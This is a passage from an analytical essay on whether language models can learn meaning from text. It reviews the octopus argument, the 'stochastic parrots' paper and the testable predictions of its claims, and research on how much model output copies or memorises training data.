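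Their first theorem is a positive result for languages in which an expression has the same value in every context where it can occur, a property they call strong transparency. Simple sums are an example, since 2+6 is 8 wherever it appears. The learner goes through all possible strings, shortest first, and checks whether each one equals 2+6. It stops at "8" and uses the position of "8" in the list to represent the sum. The same search for 5+3 also stops at "8", so the two sums get the same representation. The method is too slow to be practical, but it always finishes.

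The second theorem is a negative result about languages in which an expression's value can change with its context. The proof uses very short Python programs, each of which checks whether a number n, written in the program, is less than a quantity M. M is the same in all the programs and may be infinite. The learner never sees its value, but has to find out when the check gives the same result as the constant True.

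Suppose the learner asks about n = 3, n = 10 and n = 50, and the answer is yes each time. M could still be either infinite or 51. The check for n = 60 is true if M is infinite and false if M is 51. For any finite set of questions, some finite value of M gives the same answers as infinity but a different result for some larger n. No algorithm can therefore emulate this whole class of languages.

Merrill and colleagues took the second theorem to strengthen Bender and Koller's case, and they expected natural language to be harder still, though they did not prove it. The theorem is weaker support than it seems, because it requires perfect performance on infinitely many programs. If the numbers stop at a million, a learner can find the hidden number M with about twenty questions by repeatedly halving the range, as Merrill and colleagues' remarks on bounded cases imply. A person who could run the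 programs but not look up M would be stuck in the same way, since each run would answer only one more question of the same kind. The difficulty comes from an unlimited search for M, so it doesn't separate learners that have only text from learners with access to the world.

The first theorem is limited too, because the learner finds out which expressions are equal but doesn't connect them with anything else. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning is picking out objects in the world, a system without grounding lacks it by definition. They examine the further claim that such a system could not even behave as if it understood.

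Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, trained real networks on a language of this simple kind. The training data were 819.2 million equations between logical formulas with the same value, such as (T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F). T and F never appeared alone on one side of an equation, so the data never directly stated a formula's value. The researchers then tested whether a network with the design of the smallest GPT-2 gave the correct symbol, T or F, a higher probability than the other when completing new equations. It did so 97.0% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers presented this as a response to Bender and Koller's remark that simple sums were beyond any pure language model.

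They next changed the language so that a negated symbol could reverse the meaning of the same symbol elsewhere in the formula. The average fell to 91.1% and varied widely with the wording of the test. A second network, designed to fill gaps in a text like Google's BERT and its successor RoBERTa, dropped from 95.4% to 50.4%. Dependence on context therefore made the meaning harder to learn, as the theory suggests, but far from impossible for the GPT-2 design.

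The best answer for Bender and Koller is that the training data had to meet conditions that ordinary text does not guarantee. When the equations were sampled independently, a probe reading the network's activations could tell whether two formulas were equivalent only 50.5% of the time. It reached 98.8% when the researchers made sure that every formula also appeared as equal to itself and that every equation appeared in both directions. They also included only correct equations. The equations hold equally well if T means "false", so the network could do everything the test required without anything determining which reading was intended.

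Wu and colleagues also tested whether two existing models, GPT-2 and BERT, represent a subtle feature of English. If Lois Lane doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman, she can believe that Superman is a hero without believing that Clark Kent is. So replacing one name or description of a person with another can change whether a sentence is true when it follows a verb such as "believe" or "want", although after most verbs it makes no difference. Wu and colleagues trained a probe on pairs such as "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space". It scored 100% on simple sentences, where recognising the verb is enough. On sentences that always contained one verb of each kind, it scored 50.4% on GPT-2's activations and 51.0% on BERT's, which is no better than guessing. The study used the largest versions of GPT-2 and BERT, but both models already belonged to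 an earlier generation in 2022, so the result is weak evidence about what later models represent.

### Reading entailment off the probabilities of sentences

People's habits in choosing what to say offer another source of evidence about meaning. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, used them to recover entailment, the relation that holds between two sentences when the second must be true if the first is. They began with imaginary speakers who pick sentences at random from those they believe to be true. If the training text comes from such speakers, then

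x entails y if and only if p(xy) = p(xx)

where p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y.

For example, suppose John is equally likely to have one cat or two, and speakers know which. The only sentences are "John has a cat" and "John has at least two cats", and the example ignores where texts end. If John has two cats, a speaker says each sentence half the time. If he has one, a speaker can say only "John has a cat". The probability of "at least two" followed by "a cat" is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. The probability of "at least two" twice is also 1/8, so "at least two" entails "a cat". In the other direction, the probability of "a cat" followed by "at least two" is 1/8, but the probability of "a cat" twice is 1/8 + 1/2 = 5/8, so "a cat" doesn't entail "at least two". Someone who knew no English could reach the same result from the four probabilities alone.

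Real speakers don't pick truths at random. Grice observed that people try to be informative without saying more than they need to. Merrill and colleagues therefore modelled speakers who weigh the information in a sentence against the effort of producing it and never gain anything by repeating what the hearer already knows. For these speakers the test becomes

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where $ marks the end of a text. Roughly, x entails y if saying y after x is as pointless as saying y twice.

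This replies directly to the learnability premise, as the text contains information about meaning because people had reasons for writing it. But the proof assumes a model that has learned the exact probabilities. Merrill and colleagues estimated that running the test on four-word sentences by counting sentences would take a sample of about 10^10, which is about the size of GPT-3's training data, and that ten-word sentences would take about 10^17. A neural network can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the test depends on how likely someone is to say the same thing twice in a row. People do this so rarely that a model is barely penalized in training for getting the probability wrong. Merrill and colleagues doubted that the language models of the time would pass.

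Merrill, Wu and colleagues ran the test in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024), on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using four large collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. The scores separated entailed pairs from the others much better than chance, though far from perfectly. Models that were better at predicting text generally did better on the test, and one model whose training they could follow improved as it was trained. These results fit the idea that a model learns something about which sentences follow from which by predicting the next word.

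Unexpectedly, the test worked backwards. According to the theory, people should avoid stating what they have already implied, but in these collections the models gave entailed sentences higher probabilities than the theory allowed. The original test worked better for sentences that depended on "and" and "or". To find out why the test had reversed, the researchers took six-sentence passages from books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and online answers, and checked how often the sixth sentence followed from the first five. It did so between 0.24% and 1.88% of the time, depending on the source. Speakers who always avoided redundancy would have produced such a sentence at most about 0.001% of the time. People repeat themselves for many reasons, and the researchers suggest that explaining things is an important one.

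Bender and Koller could point out that the researchers learned which way round to read the scores only from pairs that people had labelled, and they count such labels as more than form. The test therefore needed a toehold too, but a small one, since for most of the data it amounted to knowing whether a high or a low score goes with entailment. They could also question what the scores measure. An entailed sentence often repeats words from the sentence before it, which makes those words easy to predict. Merrill and colleagues compared the test with one based on sentence length, but that comparison would not by itself rule out repetition as the explanation.

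### Matching the structure of text to the structure of the world

Piantadosi and Hill cite a result from physics against Bender and Koller's claim that no learner could reconstruct the islanders' intents from their projection into text. In "Geometry from a Time Series" (1980), Packard and colleagues showed that one can sometimes recover the shape of a system with many dimensions from a record of a single changing quantity. Text is not a physical system of this kind, so the result does not carry over directly. Piantadosi and Hill use it only to argue that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner can recover from a projection.

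Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared how language models trained only on text represent colour terms with the positions of those colours in CIELAB, a space in which distances roughly match how different two colours look to people. They found a significant correspondence, which was closer for warm colours than for cool ones. This suggests that the octopus could learn some of the relations between colours from text alone. But the researchers already knew which word went with which colour when they made the comparison, and the models did not have that information.

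Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) tested whether a model could use a few such pairings. They described simple grid worlds in text, gave a model examples of what "left" means, and checked whether it could then use "right". They ran a similar test with colours. The smaller models struggled, but the largest version of GPT-3 they tested could handle several words for which it had no examples. The grids were made of characters, so the model had to connect words with a textual representation of space. Someone who thinks grounding requires perception would not count this as grounding, but it is good evidence that a model can have much of the structure in place before it is given any such pairings.

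The main objection to this line of reply is that two structures may match in more than one way, as with the logical symbols. For example, a learner who knows only which of the words "left", "right", "up" and "down" are opposites could assign them to the four directions of a grid in eight ways. An example of "left" also fixes "right", but leaves two possibilities because "up" and "down" could still be swapped. An additional example of "up" leaves only one.

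Anders Søgaard argues in *Grounding the Vector Space of an Octopus* (2023) that even these examples may be unnecessary. The world is less regular than a grid, and people everywhere talk about roughly the same world. He holds that the patterns in which concepts occur together are therefore stable across languages and between text and images, and that these patterns are enough to establish what words refer to. If he is right, there is only one good way to match the whole vocabulary to the world, and a learner could find it without being shown a single word paired with its referent. Whether the match is unique is an empirical question, and uniqueness is probably easier to establish for common concrete nouns than for words such as "justice".

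Bender and Koller have a reply that doesn't depend on whether the match is unique. To match two structures, a learner needs access to both, and a model trained only on text has access to only one. The structure of text could be easy to match to the world without the model having matched it. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) takes an intermediate position. Structural resemblance alone is not enough, since many things resemble one another in structure without either being about the other. A model would represent part of the world only if it used the correspondence and that use explained why it succeeded at a task. On this view, the evidence has to come from interventions on models, like those researchers have carried out with board positions, and it is hard to say what would count as success in the world for a system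 that only reads and writes.

### Whether photographs or rewards supply grounding

The remaining premise is that a model's training data contain only form. This was true of GPT-2, but developers now train many models on images as well, and nearly all chatbots go through post-training. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the critics' view that, without grounding, a model's representations are cut off from reality and can have meaning only for an outside interpreter.

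An image-and-text model falls outside Bender and Koller's argument by their own definition, because captions provide the link between text and images that was missing from their test with the jumping dogs. How much meaning such a model can learn depends on how well the captions represent communicative intent, which varies. A caption helps a model learn the standing meaning of "dog", but a photograph of a living room would not show that a guest who says "It's cold in here" wants the window shut. Piantadosi and Hill noted in 2022 that models trained on images as well as text matched human judgements of meaning better than text-only models, but still lacked knowledge of the goals that lead people to use words as they do.

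Captions could also help with words that never appear in them. If the colour example is right, a model that has learned from text how "lavender" relates to other colour words needs pictures for only some of those words. A model that has learned more structure from text should therefore need fewer photographs.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's internal states to be about the world. On their account, whether a state is about the world depends on its function. A heart both pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping explains why evolution preserved hearts. Similarly, if training preserves an internal state because it tracks some fact about the world, then tracking that fact is the state's function, and the state is about that fact. Post-training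 on human preferences can create such functions when raters reward answers for being true. Mollo and Millière think pretraining alone may also do so in limited domains.

This reply depends on what the rewards measure. Raters sometimes prefer falsehoods, and training then preserves whatever produces convincing answers. Bender and Koller can also object that a model could represent the world without grasping what a speaker intends, which is what they mean by understanding.

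The case against Bender and Koller is stronger for programming languages, where they equate meaning with what a program does to its inputs. Developers can now run the code a model writes and reward the model when the outputs are right. These rewards carry information about the relation between programs and their outputs, which Bender and Koller said was missing from the text of programs. By their definition, a model trained this way can therefore learn at least part of what programs mean. The guest's remark about the cold has no equally reliable check, because only she knows for certain what she wanted.

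## 2021: what the phrase "stochastic parrot" claims and what it predicts

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which gave the account its name, is mostly about whether language models can be too big. The largest had grown from BERT's 340 million parameters in 2019 to 1.57 trillion in Google's Switch-C. The paper cites one estimate that training a single translation model, including an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. It also criticises the training data. GPT-2 was trained on pages linked from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. The makers of another large dataset dropped every page containing any of about 400 words, mostly to do with sex, which Bender and her colleagues thought would also remove writing by and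 for LGBTQ people. They advised researchers to collect only as much text as they could document. They also warned that models could repeat slurs and stereotypes, that extremist recruiters could use them to produce propaganda easily, and that readers could mistake a machine's fluent text for something a person meant. In one case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook greeting, "good morning", into "attack them".

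Gebru and Mitchell led Google's AI ethics team. In late 2020 managers asked that the paper be withdrawn or the Google employees' names removed. Gebru objected and left in early December. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google dismissed Mitchell the following February, and she appears on the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Slides by Bender (2022), also titled *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, credit three contributors who are not on the paper's author list: Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. *Stochastic Parrots*, a web page on which Bender collects press coverage, lists articles about the dispute from 3 December 2020, three months before the paper was presented at a conference. Many people therefore first heard of it as the paper behind Gebru's departure from Google. By January 2024 the phrase was familiar enough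 for the *Wall Street Journal* to run an article about it.

### The defining passage

The phrase comes late in the paper, in a section on why people take model text to be meaningful. In the section's example, GPT-3 was prompted with a question about a Russian mercenary group and produced a series of questions and answers. These include a biography of the group's leader that stays on topic for well over a hundred words and gives many dates, ranks and campaigns. Bender and colleagues call such text only "seemingly coherent". They argue that people understand one another by keeping track of each other's beliefs and aims and of what they both take for granted. People do the same when they read a stranger's text, by building a rough picture of its author. On this account, readers do this with the generated biography too, although it has no author with beliefs and aims.

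"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" found in its training data, using "probabilistic information about how they combine" but "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". A few sentences earlier, it says that the model's text is not based on communicative intent, "any model of the world", or any picture of what the reader is thinking.

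This passage contains four claims. The recombination claim is that a model stitches together sequences of forms from its training data, guided by how often they go together. The no-world-model claim is that the resulting text is not based on any internal model of the world. The no-intent claim is that the model has no communicative intent and no model of the reader's mind. The reader-illusion claim is that readers supply the coherence they find in the text.

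Any of these claims can be true without the others. A tourist who puts together a request from a phrasebook is stitching together sequences she has seen, perhaps without knowing the grammar, but she still has a communicative intent. A program that turns air pressure and wind readings into a printed forecast relies on a model of the weather but has no intent. So neither a high rate of copying nor an internal model of the world would show whether a language model has intent.

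The one reason "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" gives for the three denials is that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener" and the machine cannot share any. This is a reason to doubt communicative intent, but it has little bearing on whether the model represents the world. The program that worked out hot and cold days from an ice-cream diary had not shared thoughts with anyone either. To rule out a model of the world, the paper would need to show that predicting text never leads a network to build one, and the passage contains no such argument.

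In the newsletter post *🎯🦜*, the artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) goes through the passage sentence by sentence. He notes that much of the training data does consist of people sharing thoughts with listeners. He argues that the data leaves out the intent behind their words, so a model can reproduce the outward form of such exchanges without taking part in them. He accepts the denial of intent. He reads the denial of a world model as compatible with the model having a world of its own, made up of patterns in how people talk. He finds the denial of any model of the reader hardest to accept, because developers work hard to adjust their systems to an imagined reader, for instance through human ratings.

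### What the octopus argument supports

The no-intent claim follows most directly from the 2020 paper. Bender and colleagues cite that paper's argument and repeat its premise that the training data are only form, so the dispute over how much a learner can infer from form also applies to the no-intent claim.

The reader-illusion claim also appears in an earlier form in 2020, when the islander A finds sense in the octopus's "Cool idea, great job!". In 2021 it becomes a general account of how people read model text, stated as a conditional: if one side of a communication has no meaning, then the meaning the other side finds in it is an illusion. Because the claim starts from the premise that the model has no intent, it can't be used as evidence for that premise. The claim also holds that people interpret text in a language they know as somebody's message, whether or not it is one. This part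 doesn't depend on that premise, and could be true of readers even if the models understood every word.

The claim that language models have no model of the world is stronger than the conclusion of Bender and Koller's octopus argument. An octopus that can't connect the word "coconut" with coconuts might still have worked out a good deal about how the things mentioned in the messages are related, as Michael's octopus did with colours. Bender and Koller's argument allows for this, but denying "any model of the world" seems to rule it out.

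The recombination claim is new, and the 2020 argument does not need it. Bender and Koller granted that their octopus could generalise and write sentences nobody had sent. A system could compute its replies by an elaborate procedure other than stitching phrases together and still, on their definition, have no access to meaning. Showing that models do more than stitch therefore does not answer the octopus argument, and defending that argument does not show that models stitch. When Bender summarised the two papers side by side in her February 2026 lecture, her points about the 2021 paper covered costs, data and the power of synthetic text to oppress and mislead people, but not recombination.

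The paper's practical conclusions depend on the four claims to different degrees. The problems of carbon emissions and skewed data would remain even if every clause of the definition were false. The danger that readers will mistake synthetic text for the words of an accountable person depends on how people read and who is responsible for the text, and hardly at all on whether the model copies phrases.

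### What recombination predicts

Testing the recombination claim requires deciding how long the stitched sequences are. If they are one token long, the claim is trivial, because every text a model can write consists of tokens from its vocabulary. If they are whole paragraphs, the claim means that models mostly copy, which "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" never alleged. For sequences of five tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possibilities. A training set of 15 trillion tokens can contain at most one in 20 billion of them, so a random string of five tokens would almost never appear in it. But ordinary writing is full of stock expressions, so even a newly written human text will contain many five-token sequences that are in the training data. A useful test therefore compares model text with new human text on similar subjects. If models stitch, their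 output should share more or longer sequences with the training data than people's writing does.

A defender could say that the pieces a model stitches together are patterns, such as "X is the capital of Y", instead of exact sequences. That is reasonable, since a transformer's embeddings are well suited to such patterns. But the more abstract the patterns are, the less the claim rules out. If the rule for carrying a digit in addition counts as a pattern, then stitching includes doing arithmetic. A version of the claim that still rules something out would predict that a model does worse as a problem moves away from the wordings and combinations common in its training text, even when the problem gets no harder.

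"Haphazardly" and "stochastic" suggest that chance plays a large part in what a model writes. *In defense of stochastic parrots* illustrates "stochastic" with poker, where nobody can predict a single hand but the hands follow a known distribution over many deals. A model's next token is drawn at random in the same way, but the distribution it is drawn from may reflect a great deal of information. At a temperature close to zero, hardly any randomness is left, and nobody thinks that lowering the temperature changes whether a model is a parrot.

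Bender has since made a stronger claim about chance. In a November 2024 lecture, reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that correct output is correct "just by chance" and compared asking a model with asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that shows a stock answer when shaken. Taken literally, this claim is false. A device that ignores the question will get ten four-option questions all right about once in 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, attempts. Language models already did far better than guessing on many tests when the 2021 paper appeared, and Bender and her co-authors complained about this in the paper.

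She may have meant that nothing in the process aims at truth. A clerk who reads aloud from a good encyclopaedia in a language he does not know will nearly always be right, because the encyclopaedia is. This interpretation also predicts that the model will be right where its training text states the correct answer often and consistently, and wrong where the text has little on the subject or repeats a popular mistake.

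### What the other claims predict

Suppose that in a story Ann puts a key in a red box and later carries the box up to the attic. A model that represents the situation would encode the key's location in its activations. It should give the same answer about where the key is however the story is worded. Editing those activations to move the key from the attic to the cellar should change every answer that depends on its location, including which way Ann has to go to fetch it and whether she will pass the kitchen. A model that only associates "key" with nearby words should make mistakes when the story is reworded without changing its meaning, and editing its activations should at most swap one word for another.

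The claim as written rules out "any" model of the world. One clear example of such a model in a network therefore refutes the claim for that network, even if the example is only a model of a board game. The example would not refute the weaker claim that most of what the network writes doesn't depend on a model of the world. It also wouldn't settle whether a representation of attics learned from stories is about attics.

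If nothing in a model represents how things are, true and false statements should also come from the same process and look alike inside the model. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, write that these systems can't "make up" facts and do not make "mistakes", on the grounds that such words treat them as if they were human. Put as a prediction, this means a probe should not be able to tell a model's false statements from its true ones, except by superficial features such as how common the wording is.

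The no-intent claim is harder to test through output alone. Suppose a traveller asks which platform the 10:15 leaves from, and the train has been cancelled. A helpful clerk infers that the traveller doesn't know this and tells her. A chatbot may also tell her, but such replies are common in training text, so the answer doesn't show whether the chatbot inferred what she knew or followed a familiar pattern. It would be better evidence if researchers could edit a model's internal estimate of what the user believes and the reply changed as expected, or if the model kept the same aim through several failed attempts to get something across. Even then, philosophers could disagree about whether these states meet Grice's conditions for meaning something.

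In a footnote, Bender and colleagues discuss language models inside larger systems that steer the style or topic of the output. They write that such steering is not communicative intent, and that one way to tell the difference is to ask whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. This question is useful for a regulator, but it is a poor test for intent. The author of an anonymous smear has communicative intent but avoids all accountability, and a company could accept full legal liability for its chatbot without changing anything inside the model.

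One can test the reader-illusion claim by comparing judgements that depend on a sympathetic reader with checks that do not. If readers supply the coherence, model text should do well with human judges and much worse when a computer runs the code or a proof checker examines the argument. Good results on such checks would not refute the psychological part of the claim, that people read a mind into the text, because they can do so even when the text is correct.

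| Claim | Basis | Expected if it holds | Would count against it | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination | New in 2021 | More or longer overlaps with training text than in new human writing; worse results on rare wordings and combinations; accuracy follows how often the training text states the answer | Correct, checkable answers that copying or shuffling known phrases would almost never produce | Whether the model means anything by its text |
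| No world model | Goes beyond the 2020 argument | Answers change with wording when the situation stays the same; no internal difference between true and false statements | An edit to an internal state changes all the answers that depend on it, as predicted | How much of the output uses such states, and whether they are about the real world |
| No intent | The 2020 definition of meaning, plus the lack of interaction in training | Replies follow the wording of the prompt; no internal estimate of the reader's beliefs affects them | An internal aim or estimate of the reader's beliefs that shapes the text when edited | Whether such states amount to intending something in Grice's sense |
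| Reader illusion | Sketched in 2020; takes the no-intent claim for granted | Good ratings from human readers, poor results on mechanical checks | Programs that run and proofs that a checker accepts | Whether people also read minds into text that is correct |

### Readings that no evidence could contradict

Some ways of stating the account are compatible with any result. Bender and colleagues write that language models "only have success in tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". This would be a bold prediction if someone listed in advance the tasks that can't be approached this way. Bender and Koller did so in 2020 with simple sums and the bear, and their prediction about sums was wrong. Without a list, any task a model succeeds at can be reclassified as one that manipulating form can handle. Bender and colleagues come close to this when they describe models as able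 to "cheat" their way through tests of understanding. They had some grounds for the word in studies of superficial cues in test data, but those studies involved particular models and tests. If doing well counts as cheating regardless of how a model does it, no test can help settle whether models understand language.

The phrase "according to probabilistic information" can also be read too broadly. Every token a language model produces comes from a probability distribution. If the recombination claim means only this, it would be true of both the seven-row bigram table and a model that had just proved an important theorem by a new method, so it couldn't be used to distinguish them.

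Bender and Inie hold that even flawless performance of a task associated with intelligence does not make a system intelligent. This is a view about how to use the word "intelligent", and people may have good reasons to adopt it, but it doesn't predict anything. Bender and Inie support it with a 1976 warning from the computer scientist Drew McDermott that a researcher who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" assumes what he ought to prove. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and then seeing whether one could convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. This is good advice, and it also applies to "parrot". Anyone who believes that models haphazardly stitch phrases together should be able to argue for that without relying on the name.

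### Metaphor or description

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) uses the phrase to sum up a description of language models. It presents that description as following from how the models are trained, not as a hypothesis to be tested. The words "it can't have been" rule out the possibility that a model could turn out differently.

Since then Bender has mostly spoken of the phrase as a metaphor. In December 2024, according to WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, she called it "a way to make vivid the notion" that the systems do not understand. *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an interview article in the *Journal of Interactive Media in Education*, presents it as a metaphor for a large language model and discusses how metaphors shape public debate. Bender also called it a metaphor in a 2026 exchange with Salvaggio, which he reprinted in Cybernetic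 Forests' *On Flocks*. She said there that it had become a "shibboleth", a word people use to tell friend from foe, and that this was "not unrelated to misogyny". Salvaggio, by contrast, told an audience in Berkeley that the phrase was a technical description, meant to help people judge what they could reliably infer from a model's output, and never an indictment of what the systems could do.

Both descriptions of the phrase can be right. The parrot is a metaphor, which can be apt or misleading without being strictly true or false. But the words before the colon state how a kind of machine works, so evidence can count for or against them.

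### The model or the whole product

The paper applies the phrase to language models, which it defines as systems trained to predict strings. It does not apply the phrase to AI in general, and according to Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, the term "AI" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. Mitchell made the restriction explicit by denying, in the title of a 2026 essay, that AI is a stochastic parrot. According to Cybernetic Forests, the essay made Salvaggio hesitate to extend the metaphor to agents, systems in which several models work on a task together. He had been calling these "stochastic flocks".

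Near its end, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" narrows the phrase further, to a way of using a language model. It discusses speech recognition, where a language model helps choose among possible transcriptions of what someone said, and asks how to keep this benefit while avoiding the harms of "LMs used as stochastic parrots." A model that ranks "their" above "there" in a transcript is helping to recover a human speaker's words, so the phrase doesn't apply to it. The phrase applies only when someone has the model write text of its own.

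The phrase has been used more broadly in public. *Media*, Bender's page of press appearances, lists a 2023 interview from *La Repubblica* whose headline quotes her as saying that ChatGPT is only a parrot, and a 2025 interview from the Swiss broadcaster RTS that quotes her as saying that AI is a stochastic parrot with no faculty of reasoning. Editors write headlines and may have shortened what she said. The page also lists an interview with *IEEE Spectrum* of 30 June 2026, headlined "Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on 'Stochastic Parrots'".

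Bender's recent statements treat chatbots as covered by the 2021 definition. In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), she said that language models only manipulate form and that readers reconstruct an author's thoughts by reflex. In November 2026, she pointed out in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) that companies pay people to write sample dialogues. They also choose features that strengthen the illusion, she said, such as the pronoun "I" and the dots that appear before a reply, as if someone were typing. These observations support the reader-illusion claim, and anyone can check them by looking at the products. They don't show that a model trained on those dialogues still works as the 2021 definition describes.

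The difference between model and product matters most when a chatbot can look things up. Salvaggio considers one that checks live data on whether a train has left. He thinks this makes the chatbot more useful but changes little about meaning, since the data reach the model as more text. One can argue that about the language model alone, but it is less convincing about the product, because if the train is late, the timetable changes and so does the answer. The departure time also can't be a sequence stitched together from the training data, because it didn't exist when the model was trained. A fair test therefore has to specify whether it concerns the model or the product, since evidence about a chatbot with a search engine doesn't settle what the network inside it does.

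### How others took it up

In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive Sam Altman posted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". According to Tyson in *LLM?*, Bender thinks he totally missed the point. The post has some force against the recombination claim, because if stitching only means reusing phrases, people do it constantly too. It has none against the no-intent claim, because the defining passage contrasts models with people on this point, and Altman presumably wanted his readers to take something from the post. In her 2026 lecture on dehumanisation, Bender says people who think as Altman does ask her how one knows that she isn't a stochastic parrot herself. She includes the question because she thinks the comparison belittles people.

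By 2025 the phrase had come to stand for one side of the debate over language models. In the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks*, Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who had led a 2023 paper that claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. When Salvaggio defended the phrase to a room of people who design AI agents, he found that some stopped listening as soon as they heard it.

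Late in 2025 the writer Dan Kagan-Kans blamed the phrase for persuading much of the left that questions about AI's abilities were settled. He wrote that treating AI as autocomplete was perhaps defensible in 2023, when chatbots were more toy than tool, but no longer was. Salvaggio answered that serious critics had never based their case on the systems being useless. That is true of the arguments about labour, energy, data and accountability, but less true of the argument about language understanding. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" did say in its section on that subject what kind of task the models could succeed at, and Bender and Koller had gone further by naming examples. Kagan-Kans moves too quickly from usefulness to understanding, because a system can become very useful and still fit the definition of a stochastic parrot in every respect.

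## How much model text is copied from the training data

If the recombination claim is right, model output should share more or longer runs of words with the training text than new human writing does. Since 2021 researchers have tested this by counting how many of the two-word runs in a model's output are absent from the training data, then doing the same for three-word runs, and so on.

### Comparing model text with human text

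In *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021), McCoy and colleagues measured copying by GPT-2 and several smaller models, using a set of measures they called RAVEN. They compared the models' text with human text from the same sources that they had kept out of training. In the Wikipedia data, 6% of the two-word sequences in the human text were new, compared with 2% to 3% in the models' text. For three-word sequences, the figures were 31% and 17% to 22%. For sequences longer than six words, nearly all of those in the models' text were new, a higher share than in the human text.

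Stitching together short pieces would produce roughly this pattern. The seven-row bigram table is an extreme case, since none of its word pairs is new but half of its six-word sentences are. Stitching doesn't as easily explain why the models sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words, or why GPT-2 made up words that were usually well formed. GPT-2 could have assembled such a word from familiar tokens, but it can't have copied the whole word.

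*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) repeated the comparison with models trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of text, and got nearly the opposite result. It also found that this kind of baseline can make models look more original than they are, because a quarter of the human text held back from the Pile shared a 50-token sequence with the training data. The researchers therefore compared the models' text with documents written after the Pile was compiled. The models' text was slightly more novel for sequences of up to four tokens and less novel for longer ones, and larger models produced less novel text than smaller ones. Some of the overlap is material that people would also copy. For example, one 64-token sequence that a model produced occurs 213,000 times in the Pile and is code that programmers use to load Linux libraries.

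Chatbots also reproduce existing text when answering ordinary requests. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) used public web pages as a stand-in for training data that developers keep secret. It found that models produce, more often than people do, moderately long strings that already exist online. In extreme cases, nearly 100% of a response matched existing text, often in snippets from several sources. Those responses fit the 2021 description almost exactly, but they are rare.

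These newer models therefore do produce longer overlaps, as predicted, but the difference is one of degree. However, overlap is weak evidence about how a model produced its text, since even a lawyer who understands every clause of a standard contract will write one that closely matches thousands of others.

### What models can reproduce word for word

Studies of memorisation measure how much training text a model can reproduce, whether or not it normally does so. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) counted a 50-token passage (about 25 words) as memorised if the model reproduced it exactly when given the text before it. By this measure GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, had memorised at least 1% of its training data, the Pile.

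In a sample weighted towards passages that occur many times, a tenfold increase in model size raised the share that models reproduced by 19 percentage points. Models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the training data, but did so much more often when there were hundreds of copies. They also reproduced more passages when given more of the preceding text, with the share rising from 33% after 50 tokens to 65% after 450. To find out whether the larger models were just better at guessing, Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-2, which was trained on different text. It completed about 6% of them correctly, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a model of similar size trained on the Pile completed 40%.

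Averages hide large differences between individual works. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. For each book they calculated how much of the text lies in passages that a model would reproduce at least half the time, given the words before them. The results for two novels show the range:

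| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.26% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 4.40% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.08% | 0.26% |

Most models had memorised little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced only about 0.6% of a random sample of passages from the book collection, even by a much looser standard that counts a passage if the model reproduces it in at least one attempt in a thousand. By that standard it had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. Cooper and colleagues also got it to write out all 304 pages of the first Harry Potter book almost without error. Lemley, a law professor, had expected a figure of one or two percent, according to Understanding AI's *Meta’s Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter* (2025). Model size and a book's popularity don't fully explain how much a model memorises. By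 the looser standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek and Alibaba models of similar size had memorised about 4% and 6%.

Commercial systems also memorise training text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book near-verbatim, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%.

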